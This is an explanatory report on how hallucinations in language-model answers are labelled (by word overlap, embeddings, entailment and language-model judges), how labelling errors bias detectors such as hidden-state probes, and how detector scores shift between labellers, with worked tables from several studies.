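# Automatic labels for hallucinations in language-model outputs: how they are made, how their errors spread, and how detectors are trained on them

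## Hallucinations, labels and detectors

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece. The text reads fluently whether or not it is right, and researchers call it a hallucination when it is false or when nothing in the source material supports it. A hallucination detector is a second, usually much smaller program that estimates the chance that a given answer is a hallucination. The detector learns from examples, so a person or procedure (the labeller) must first label hundreds or thousands of answers as hallucinated or good. In this report, a label of 1 means hallucinated and 0 means good, and a higher detector score means that a hallucination is more likely.

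A claim can be unsupported without being false, even in a simple answer. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of France, the reference answer is "Paris", and a model answers "Paris, on the Seine". This answer meets the standard of factual correctness, which requires only that it contain no false claim. But the reference doesn't mention the river, so the answer is a hallucination under faithfulness, which requires a given text or reference answer to support every claim. Conversely, a model that copies a mistake from an article it is summarising makes a claim that is faithful to the article but false.

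Researchers disagree on which criterion to use. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, chose faithfulness for Trivia+, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. They label a whole answer a hallucination if even one sentence contradicts the documents or has no basis in them, though they acknowledge that some such sentences are true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, asked only whether a statement is true, without using a source text. A detector that learned one set of labels perfectly would still make mistakes by the standard of the other.

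Careful human labeling takes a lot of work under either criterion. Chen and colleagues put 18 fluent English speakers through two rounds of training and audited their work. Even so, a single annotator was only about 77 percent accurate, and pairs who agreed were 89 percent accurate. Much of the difficulty probably came from the length of the documents, which averaged 9,300 characters and ran as long as 94,000. To get labels good enough for testing detectors, the team collected up to six votes per sentence.

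### Counting errors on 100 answers

Take 100 answers with careful labels, 30 of them hallucinated and 70 good, and an invented detector that flags 36.

| | Detector flags it (1) | Detector passes it (0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (1) | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Good (0) | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The 12 good answers the detector flags are false positives, and the 6 hallucinations it misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 24/36 = 0.67. Recall is the share of hallucinations the detector catches, 24/30 = 0.80. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. Accuracy is the share of all answers on which the detector and the label agree, 82/100 = 0.82. Accuracy makes a detector look better than it is when hallucinations are rare. A detector that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.70 on these answers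 but a recall of zero.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the detector flagged 36 percent of answers at random, it would agree with the labels on 0.36 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.556 of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.82 − 0.556)/(1 − 0.556) = 0.59. The detector that never flags gets a kappa of 0. Kappa is also the usual measure of how well two labellers agree, and the same table can describe a cheap labeller instead of a detector. The labeller's flip rates would then be 12/70, or 17 percent, for good answers and 6/30, or 20 percent, for hallucinated ones.

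All these figures except AUC depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an answer. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The 100 answers form 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. From the table, we know that the detector flags the hallucinated answer and passes the good one in 24 × 58 = 1,392 pairs, and does the reverse in 6 × 12 = 72. The order of the other 636 depends on the scores themselves, so the AUC could lie anywhere from 0.66 to 0.97. A detector can therefore have a good AUC but poor accuracy if it ranks answers well and its threshold is in the wrong place.

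### Hidden states and probes

A system can check every answer at the time of use without a trained detector. It can search for documents and compare the answer with them, which requires an up-to-date index. It can have a second model check the answer, which adds a model call. Or it can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, on the theory that invented details vary between attempts.

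In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) measured how much time trained detectors add. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, took 4.33 seconds on average to generate an answer on their hardware, and their detectors added between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds. By comparison, Chen and colleagues used three further answers to the same question for their sampling check, which would add about 13 seconds if the model generated them one after another.

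The detectors are this fast because they work on numbers that the model has already computed. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of layers. For every token, each layer computes a new list from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. These new lists are called hidden states, and the model uses those from the last layer to predict the next token. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token, so a ten-token answer has 320 hidden states.

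A probe is a small detector that reads only hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a single one, usually from the last token of the answer at some middle layer. With h for that list of numbers, the probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by its own weight and adds up the results. Adding b shifts the total, and the sigmoid converts it to p, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is a hallucination. Geometrically, w is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe measures how far along it an answer lies. Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the examples, where y is the label. The label is the only term in this formula that refers to truth or support, so the probe learns to reproduce the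 labeller's output, whatever that output was based on.

A probe of this size has 4,097 numbers to set, so a few dozen labels are not enough. With fewer than 4,097 examples, some w almost always separates the 1s from the 0s perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit on the training examples proves nothing. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights, but it only reduces the number of labels needed. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that a method restricted to three directions beat a regularised probe on all dimensions with 200 labels or fewer, and that the full probe overtook it from 500 labels on. Azaria and Mitchell tested for memorisation by shuffling their labels at random. Their probe, a small neural network, still fitted 62.5 percent of the shuffled training labels, where 50 percent would mean no memorising, compared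 with 86.4 percent of the real ones.

### Many cheap labels

Weak supervision means training on imperfect labels that are easy to produce in bulk, instead of a few careful ones. In this field, the labeller may be a program that looks for the reference answer inside the model's answer, or a second language model instructed to judge the answer. When the labeller is a checker that needs a lot of computation, the training is a form of distillation, because the checker runs once per training example and the trained probe then approximates its verdicts with very little computation. Researchers don't expect every label to be right, but they hope that with enough labels the errors average out.

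The training rule shows that this hope is reasonable when the labelling errors are unrelated to anything in the hidden states. Each example moves w by an amount proportional to (y − p)h, which is along its own hidden state for a label of 1 and in the opposite direction for a label of 0, so a wrong label moves w the wrong way. If the wrongly labelled answers have nothing else in common, these wrong moves don't add up to a consistent direction. As long as right labels outnumber wrong ones, the probe still ends up with roughly the direction it would have learned from clean labels, though it needs more examples.

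Labelling errors bias a probe when they share a feature that the probe can detect. Suppose the probe is meant to flag factual errors, but the labeller marks "Paris, on the Seine" and every similar answer as hallucinated because of the added detail. Added detail makes an answer longer and changes its content, and both leave traces in the hidden states. The wrong labels therefore all push the probe in the same direction, and it learns to flag detail. More examples from the same labeller reinforce this error, and a test set from that labeller counts it as correct.

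It is still partly unclear how often real labellers err in this second way. Chen and colleagues argue that errors by language models and human annotators are tied to particular answers. They cite 2022 work on text classification in which BERT, an older language model, withstood random label errors but not those of weak supervision. Their own training experiment, which used one detector on one dataset, gives this contrast little support. With errors in about 15 percent of the training labels, the F1 of their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter detector fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, with no significant difference between random errors and the other kinds.

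### From written statements to model output

The first probes for truth did not need weak labels, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a truth signal in hidden states without using any labels. The following year, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on labelled sentences. They reasoned that a model has to represent whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that people once believed this.

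They made most of their 6,084 sentences from tables of facts. Filling a template with the right table entry gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and using an entry from another row gave a false version, with 34 in place of 1. They ran each sentence through OPT-6.7b, another open Meta model, and through Llama 2 7B, and recorded the hidden state of the last token. They then trained their network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it classified 71 percent of sentences correctly for OPT and 83 percent for Llama. When they instead showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it whether a sentence was true, it was right about 54 percent of the time. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reuses their network, and *LUMOS* (2026) adapts the method to multiple-choice questions.

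A weakness of made-up sentences, though, is that they are all alike. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) point out in *Truth is Universal* that Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative sentences, and cite evidence that a linear probe trained this way fails on sentences containing "not". Models' own answers vary even more. When Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 statements and three people check them on the web, accuracy dropped to between 56 and 64 percent, depending on the layer. Part of the drop came from the threshold, since the network classified about 70 percent of the statements as true when fewer than half were. Tuning the threshold on a portion of the statements raised accuracy to between 65 and 71 percent.

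Lee and colleagues found a sharper drop in performance. Their linear probe reached an average AUC of 0.952 across three models and three datasets of ready-made texts, in which good and hallucinated versions come in pairs. In a small pilot, they then applied the direction that separates the two kinds of text to answers that the model had generated itself. The AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The pilot used a single model and 817 examples, but it suggests that anyone who wants to detect hallucinations in a model's own output should train the detector on that output, for which a table of facts can't supply the labels.

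Azaria and Mitchell had already tried GPT-4 as the labeller. It agreed with the human verdict on 84.4 percent of the 245 statements (kappa 0.69), while the three people agreed with one another 97.8 percent of the time (kappa 0.96). In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) relied entirely on such labels. After closely reproducing the original results, they had Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b answer trivia questions ten times each. They used GPT-4o mini to compare every answer with the reference, and kept the questions that a model got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers averaged between 56 and 59 percent accuracy, where guessing gives about 50.

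Servedio and colleagues conclude that such probes are inadequate for real use. Their figure may understate how well the probe works, because they deliberately kept questions that the model answers inconsistently. They also concede that their data would benefit from more thorough human checking, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be errors by GPT-4o mini.

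## Labels from comparison with a reference answer

Servedio and colleagues used GPT-4o mini only to decide whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, and much simpler programs can attempt the same comparison. Question-answering datasets already include short reference answers, so a researcher can have a model answer thousands of questions and label all the answers within minutes. The programs measure how closely an answer resembles the reference, or check whether it follows from it, without looking anything up. Researchers then take a close match or a positive check as a sign that the answer is right.

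### Matching words

The strictest comparison is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. If the reference is "Paris", it rejects "The capital of France is Paris". Substring match is looser. The program converts both texts to lower case, strips the punctuation and labels the answer 0 if it contains the reference and 1 if it doesn't. The surrounding text makes no difference, so "Paris, on the Danube" and "Lyon, Marseille or Paris" both get a 0.

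ROUGE-L gives partial credit. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, designed it to score automatic summaries against summaries written by people. It relies on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words, the answer has n, and the longest common subsequence has L, then

R = L/m, P = L/n, and F = (1 + β²)RP/(R + β²P).

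R is recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and P is precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. A larger β gives recall more weight. Hallucination researchers usually set β to 1, which simplifies the formula to F = 2L/(m + n). If a question has several references, they use the answer's highest score. They then choose a threshold and label every answer that scores below it as hallucinated.

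The table shows both labellers applied to seven answers. The rows on episodes, maps and Jane Austen are examples from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025).

| Reference | Model's answer | Right? | Substring match | ROUGE-L | Label at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | yes | good | 2/7 = 0.29 | hallucinated |
| Paris | Paris, on the Seine | yes | good | 2/5 = 0.40 | good |
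| Paris | Paris, on the Danube | no | good | 2/5 = 0.40 | good |
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813 | yes | good | 2/13 = 0.15 | hallucinated |
| Relief | Elevation | yes | hallucinated | 0 | hallucinated |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | no | hallucinated | 2/4 = 0.50 | good |
| In the summer of 1914 | In the summer of 1915 | no | hallucinated | 8/10 = 0.80 | good |

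The first and last rows show the two ways ROUGE-L goes wrong. "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but five of its six words are not in the reference, so it scores just below 0.3. "In the summer of 1915" shares four of its five words with the reference, but the year, the only word that matters, is different. ROUGE-L takes word order into account, but this helps little. In Lin's example, "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5 against "police killed the gunman".

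The first kind of error depends on the answer's length. An answer that contains the whole reference has L = m, so it scores 2m/(m + n). This is above 0.3 only if the answer is less than 5.67 times as long as the reference. For a one-word reference, the limit is five words. At a threshold of 0.5, the answer must be less than three times as long, so the four-word answer "Paris, on the Seine" fails when the reference is "Paris". Lin's formula didn't have this problem in its original use, because the summarisation contests of the time set β so high that only recall counted.

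Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 are both common. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3, while most of the other detector papers surveyed in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) used 0.5. Some researchers report results at several thresholds to show that their choice doesn't matter. Qiu and Miikkulainen varied theirs from 0.1 to 1.0, and their detector outperformed its competitors at every threshold. But the detector's AUC generally rose with the threshold while that of most competitors fell, so the size of its lead depended on the choice. *FUSE* (2026) includes a similar check for questions about images. Such checks can't rule out an error present at every threshold, and n is in the denominator of the score whatever the threshold is.

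### Comparing meanings

Embedding similarity is meant to recognise that different words, such as "elevation" and "relief", can mean the same thing. A small language model, the encoder, is trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The program compares the embeddings of the answer and the reference, a and b, by their cosine, a·b/(|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It labels the answer as hallucinated if the cosine is below a threshold, such as the published choice of 0.9. BERTScore, a variant, computes an embedding for every token, pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and combines the similarities into an F score.

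Two texts can have similar embeddings without agreeing. An encoder is likely to place "In the summer of 1914" close to "In the summer of 1915", for example. The threshold is also hard to set. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement with human labels changed sharply with the threshold, both for embedding similarity and for ROUGE-L. The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were, and a badly chosen one gave nearly every answer the same label. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (2024) combines the two measures and accepts an answer if either exceeds 0.5. This keeps some correct answers that one measure alone would reject, but it can also let through more wrong ones.

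Entailment is a stricter relation than similarity. A natural-language-inference model estimates the probability that one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Valjakka and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model of this kind, with the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and labelled an answer as hallucinated if the probability was below 0.5. This method comes close to the definition of faithfulness, since anything the reference doesn't support should lower the probability. But it is a poor test of factual correctness, because true statements missing from the reference should lower the probability too. When Valjakka and colleagues compared the labels with human judgments of factual correctness, at least 98 percent of the errors were false positives.

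If the answer were the premise and the reference the hypothesis, the model would estimate whether the answer implies the reference, and added detail would no longer count against the answer. "Paris, on the Seine" and "Paris, on the Danube" would then both pass. The reference "Paris" contains no information about rivers, so no comparison with it can distinguish these two answers unless the labeller uses outside knowledge.

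### Detector scores under two labellers

Janiak and colleagues examined how much the choice of labeller changes the reported quality of detectors, in a study posted in August 2025 and published at the EMNLP conference that November. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 3,610 Google queries from NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 questions from SQuAD. In the zero-shot setting, the models received only the question and an instruction to be brief. In the few-shot setting, they also saw five examples of short answers.

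The team labelled every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge classified each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal by comparing it with the reference. Refusals counted as hallucinations, although a refusal such as "I don't have enough information" contains no false claim. The study's criterion for a hallucination is therefore closer to "doesn't give the reference answer" than to "makes a false claim". The difference matters in some settings. For example, Llama refused 924 of the SQuAD questions in the few-shot setting.

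Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions and agreed with a kappa of 0.799. Against their verdicts, ROUGE-L and the judge both had a recall of 0.957, but ROUGE-L had a precision of 0.401 and the judge 0.736. These figures are consistent with 70 of the 200 answers being hallucinated. In that case, both methods would have caught 67 of the 70, but ROUGE-L would also have wrongly flagged 100 of the other 130 answers, and the judge 24. The same counts reproduce the study's agreement figures, 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the judge, if those are Cohen's kappa.

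The text of the August version contradicts these results. It describes ROUGE-L as having high precision and missing many hallucinations, but the accompanying table and the abstract both report low precision and high recall. The table is almost certainly right, because the other results also show ROUGE-L rejecting too many answers. In the zero-shot setting, ROUGE-L counted 7.8 percent of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge counted 39.0 percent.

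A precision of 0.401 is still too low for ordinary answers, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included cases where the two labellers conflicted, to study how ROUGE-L fails. Given the counts above, between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers must have been such conflicts. Across all the zero-shot answers, taking the judge's verdicts as correct, ROUGE-L's average precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama. BERTScore's was lower, at 0.59 and 0.61. SummaC, which uses entailment, reached 0.65 and 0.62.

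The team next used both sets of labels to score six detectors. None of them needs labels for training, so a change of labeller could change only their test scores. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of an answer are under the model, and LN-Entropy averages a similar quantity over ten sampled answers. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states differ between samples, while eRank and LogDet measure the spread of the hidden states within one answer. The table gives the zero-shot AUCs, averaged over the three datasets, and includes answer length as a seventh detector.

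| | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
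| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The abstract reports drops of "up to 45.9%". This figure is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference, 0.268, by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives a drop of 31 percent. (They do divide by the starting value when comparing zero-shot and few-shot results, so the same change appears there as a smaller percentage.) Neither percentage accounts for guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

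The results for Llama don't support the study's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods". Perplexity and semantic entropy stayed about the same on average, and LN-Entropy improved on all three datasets. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832. With Mistral, every detector's average fell, though semantic entropy lost only 0.019 on TriviaQA.

Changing the labeller also changed the ranking of the detectors. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, eRank had the highest AUC of the six under ROUGE-L labels, 0.925, compared with 0.836 for semantic entropy. Under the judge's labels, semantic entropy ranked first with 0.729, and eRank had 0.678. Janiak and colleagues, who had adapted eRank for this task themselves, present it as an example of how ROUGE-L can mislead people who develop detectors.

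### Answer length

Answer length outperformed all six detectors under ROUGE-L labels, for both models. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers it reached an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.634 under the judge's labels. Most of this gap follows from the formula, because a longer answer has a larger n and so tends to score lower. Length therefore helps to determine the label. Janiak and colleagues found that answers longer than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. A 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if it shares at least 18 words with the reference, in order, and most references in these datasets are far shorter than 18 words.

 

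Many detectors also respond to length. The probability that a model assigns to a whole answer is a product of one factor per token, each below 1, so it shrinks as the answer grows, and a detector that relies on low probability will tend to flag long answers. Detectors that read hidden states, such as EigenScore and eRank, also respond to length. Across the two models, the correlation between score and length was 0.83 and 0.89 for EigenScore, 0.76 and 0.80 for eRank, and 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. EigenScore and eRank also lost more performance than semantic entropy when the labels came from the judge instead of ROUGE-L. Part of their measured performance under ROUGE-L labels therefore comes from predicting labelling errors.

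Length does appear to carry some real signal, since the answers that the judge rejected also tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, or that one mistake leads to others. They argue that length rivals complex detectors even under the judge's labels. In the few-shot setting, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUC of 0.713 for Mistral, ahead of every detector except semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the best length measure was the variation in length between samples, at 0.751, behind perplexity, semantic entropy and LN-Entropy. But the same measure reached only 0.610 for Mistral, and choosing the best of three length measures after seeing the results makes length look somewhat better than it is.

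Santilli and colleagues took a less favourable view of length as a detector. In their tests on four models and four datasets, length did well under word-overlap and embedding labels but ranked last under labels from judges. The two studies agree that length inflates scores under overlap labels but disagree on how well it detects answers that are actually wrong.

Janiak and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no claims. "It is Paris" scores 0.5 against "Paris", and "It is Paris. It is Paris." scores 0.29. On NQ-Open, the AUC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. On SQuAD it rose from 0.842 to 0.948, and on TriviaQA from 0.843 to 0.919. Repetition probably pushes more correct answers below the threshold, so the labels depend more on length and a detector that responds to length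 matches them more often. Janiak and colleagues don't name the detector. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity, but perplexity's AUC on SQuAD was 0.516, so the SQuAD figures must come from something else or contain an error.

One remedy is to return to recall and require a score of 1, so that every word of the reference must appear in the answer in the right order. This is close to substring match, and repetition can't change the result for an answer that already passes. Santilli and colleagues compared seven labellers with human verdicts on 450 answers. This rule agreed with people better than the other overlap and embedding rules, but less well than the two model-based judges. They warn that a model can exploit the rule by listing several answers along with the right one.

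Another remedy is to make the answers shorter. When Mistral was given five examples of short answers, the share of its NQ-Open answers that ROUGE-L accepted rose from 7.8 to 20.9 percent, while the share that the judge accepted fell from 39.0 to 35.8 percent. The examples had mostly changed the format of the answers. Even then, answer length as a predictor of hallucination had an average AUC of 0.865 under ROUGE-L labels and 0.693 under the judge's.

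## Labels from a language-model judge

A large language model can recognise that "Paris, on the Seine" is correct and "Paris, on the Danube" is wrong, even when the reference is only "Paris", if its training text contained enough about the city. It can also apply a written rule about what counts as an error. Many researchers therefore use one to label outputs and call it a judge. The judge needs only a prompt and no training examples, so its labels depend on how the prompt is worded.

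### From prompt to label

A judge's prompt normally contains the question, a reference answer or source text, the answer to label, and a rule that defines a hallucination. A program inserts each question, reference and answer into a fixed template, sends the result to the judge and reads the label from the reply. Some researchers leave out the reference. For one of the datasets in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini labelled long answers using only what it had learned in training. Without a reference or web search, a judge can't reliably catch errors about facts it hasn't learned.

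The judge's reply may be a single word. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), the judges returned "true" or "false" with an explanation. The prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* contains worked examples, followed by the new case and the word "Correctness". The judge continues the text with one of three verdicts, which the program reduces to two labels.

Other judges return a score. *HalluScan* (2026) has the judge split an answer into separate claims and check each one. The score is

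1 − (number of supported claims)/(number of claims),

and a threshold turns it into a label. "Paris, on the Danube" makes two claims, one of them false, so it scores 0.5. A twenty-claim answer with one invented date scores only 0.05 and would pass at most thresholds. To label an answer as hallucinated whenever any claim fails, the program has to flag every score above zero.

### Two definitions of a hallucination

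Valjakka and colleagues, at the University of Helsinki, wrote out faithfulness and factual correctness as formal rules. Let a be the answer, R the set of reference answers, and c any claim that a makes. R ⊨ c means that the references give enough evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that they contradict it. The two labels are then

y_faith = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise;

y_fact = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific, checkable and false, and 0 otherwise.

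A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, and this gap produces the one disagreement in the table.

| Answer, when the reference is "Paris" | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, on the Danube | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, on the Seine | 1 | 0 |

Valjakka and colleagues identify the last row, a correct answer with a true addition, as the case where the criteria differ. Read literally, the formulas also differ on vague remarks. For example, "Paris, a city worth visiting" has no support in the reference but contains no specific detail that could be false.

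Published prompts don't always make clear which definition applies. *HalluScan* has its judge check claims against both the supplied text and general knowledge, and calls the result a faithfulness score, although only general knowledge would support the claim about the Seine. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, had GPT-4 decide whether an answer meant the same as the expected one. Valjakka and colleagues class this as a form of faithfulness because it doesn't separately check whether the answer is true.

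### Seven judges and 900 answers

To measure how much the definition matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected 300 questions: 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 101 questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts, and 99 questions from TruthfulQA that invite a common misconception. Three open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, giving 900 answers.

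One person labelled every answer for factual correctness, comparing it with the reference first and consulting Wikipedia or other web sources if the reference couldn't settle a specific claim. An answer with any wrong detail counted as a hallucination, even if its main point was right. Vague answers and expressions of uncertainty counted as good unless they contained a specific error. The annotator labelled 401 answers as hallucinations and 499 as good. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (kappa = 0.808).

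Seven judges then labelled the same answers. Four were commercial models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7), and three were small open ones (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as "any claim that is not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer", and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt distinguished information that the reference contradicts from information that it lacks, and gave the judge a series of yes-or-no questions for reaching the label.

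The table shows the results for Mistral's answers, of which 147 were good and 153 hallucinated. FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | FP / FN | Kappa, factual prompt | FP / FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
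| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. These included all 153 hallucinated answers but also 144 of the 147 good ones, so its kappa was close to zero. With the other prompt, the same model passed 107 of the good answers and caught 136 of the hallucinated ones.

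GPT-5.4's near-zero kappa measures agreement with people who applied a different definition, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is a poor judge. Most of the 144 answers probably did contain something that the reference didn't support. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 119 of the 147 good answers under the same prompt, so it seems to have let true additions through despite the instructions. Its labels were closer to factual correctness, but it may not have followed the prompt as well. Settling this would take human labels for faithfulness, which Valjakka and colleagues leave to future work. Without checking a sample by hand, someone who used either judge with the first prompt couldn't know which definition the labels followed.

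The prompt change raised kappa in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and answering model. In all 21, it reduced false positives and increased false negatives. False negatives may have increased because a judge that allows true but unsupported details has to identify the false ones, which it would catch automatically if it flagged every unsupported detail.

Kappa fell in two combinations, and Llama-3-8B was the judge in both. On Mistral's answers, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations under the factual prompt. Yet all seven judges had passed a preliminary test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that small models can understand the rule but don't apply it reliably to realistic answers.

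### Definition, layout and added detail

Besides using a different definition, the factual prompt was longer than the other and guided the judge step by step. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, so that each definition had a short version and a step-by-step version. GPT-5 mini labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

| Definition | Layout | Kappa | False positives (of 499) | False negatives (of 401) |
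|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
| Faithfulness | step by step | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| Factual correctness | short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| Factual correctness | step by step | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the definition affected the labels far more than changing the layout. Between the two short prompts, 29.6 percent of the labels changed, compared with 4.3 percent between the two factual prompts. The step-by-step layout lowered agreement under the faithfulness definition. Under the factual definition, GPT-5 mini made 116 errors with the step-by-step prompt and 127 with the short one, but this difference is hardly more than chance variation, because it had made 124 errors with the identical step-by-step prompt in the main experiment.

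The short factual prompt, which is a few lines long, defines a hallucination as a claim that the reference contradicts or that is false in a specific detail. It adds, "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." That sentence changes the correct label for "Paris, on the Seine" from 1 to 0. The change also depends on dropping the faithfulness prompt's ban on outside knowledge, since a judge under that ban couldn't establish that the Seine runs through Paris.

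With the short prompts, switching to the new definition lowered the share of good answers that GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged from 53 to 12 percent, but raised the share of hallucinated answers that it missed from 3 to 17 percent.

A second experiment used the same faithfulness prompt but changed the answers. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each of the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as good down to the part that answered the question. The model could delete words but not add, change or reorder them. Human auditors compared the cut versions with the originals and rejected two. The other 138 went from an average of 48.4 words to 15.6.

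GPT-5 mini flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9 percent), but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2 percent). The label changed from hallucinated to good for 45 answers and from good to hallucinated for four. One of the 45 correctly named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and also mentioned that it is the capital of Victoria.

Added material therefore explains more than half of these false positives. It doesn't explain the 32 that remained, though some of those may still have contained extra detail, because the auditors checked only that the main answer had survived. Deletion also shortens an answer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of unsupported claims from the effect of length. The comparison of prompts helps separate them, because GPT-5 mini passed many of the same answers at full length after the definition changed.

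### The simpler labellers on the same answers

Valjakka and colleagues also ran ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the entailment model on the 900 answers. They gave the first two an advantage by choosing each threshold to maximise agreement with the human labels. They chose it on two thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third, in rotation. They left the entailment model at its usual threshold of 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest kappas across the three answering models.

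| Labeller | False positives (of 499) | False negatives (of 401) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 468 | 6 | 0.025 to 0.053 |
| BERTScore | 146 | 123 | 0.318 to 0.486 |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 0.353 to 0.473 |
| GPT-5 mini, factual prompt | 58 | 66 | 0.626 to 0.770 |

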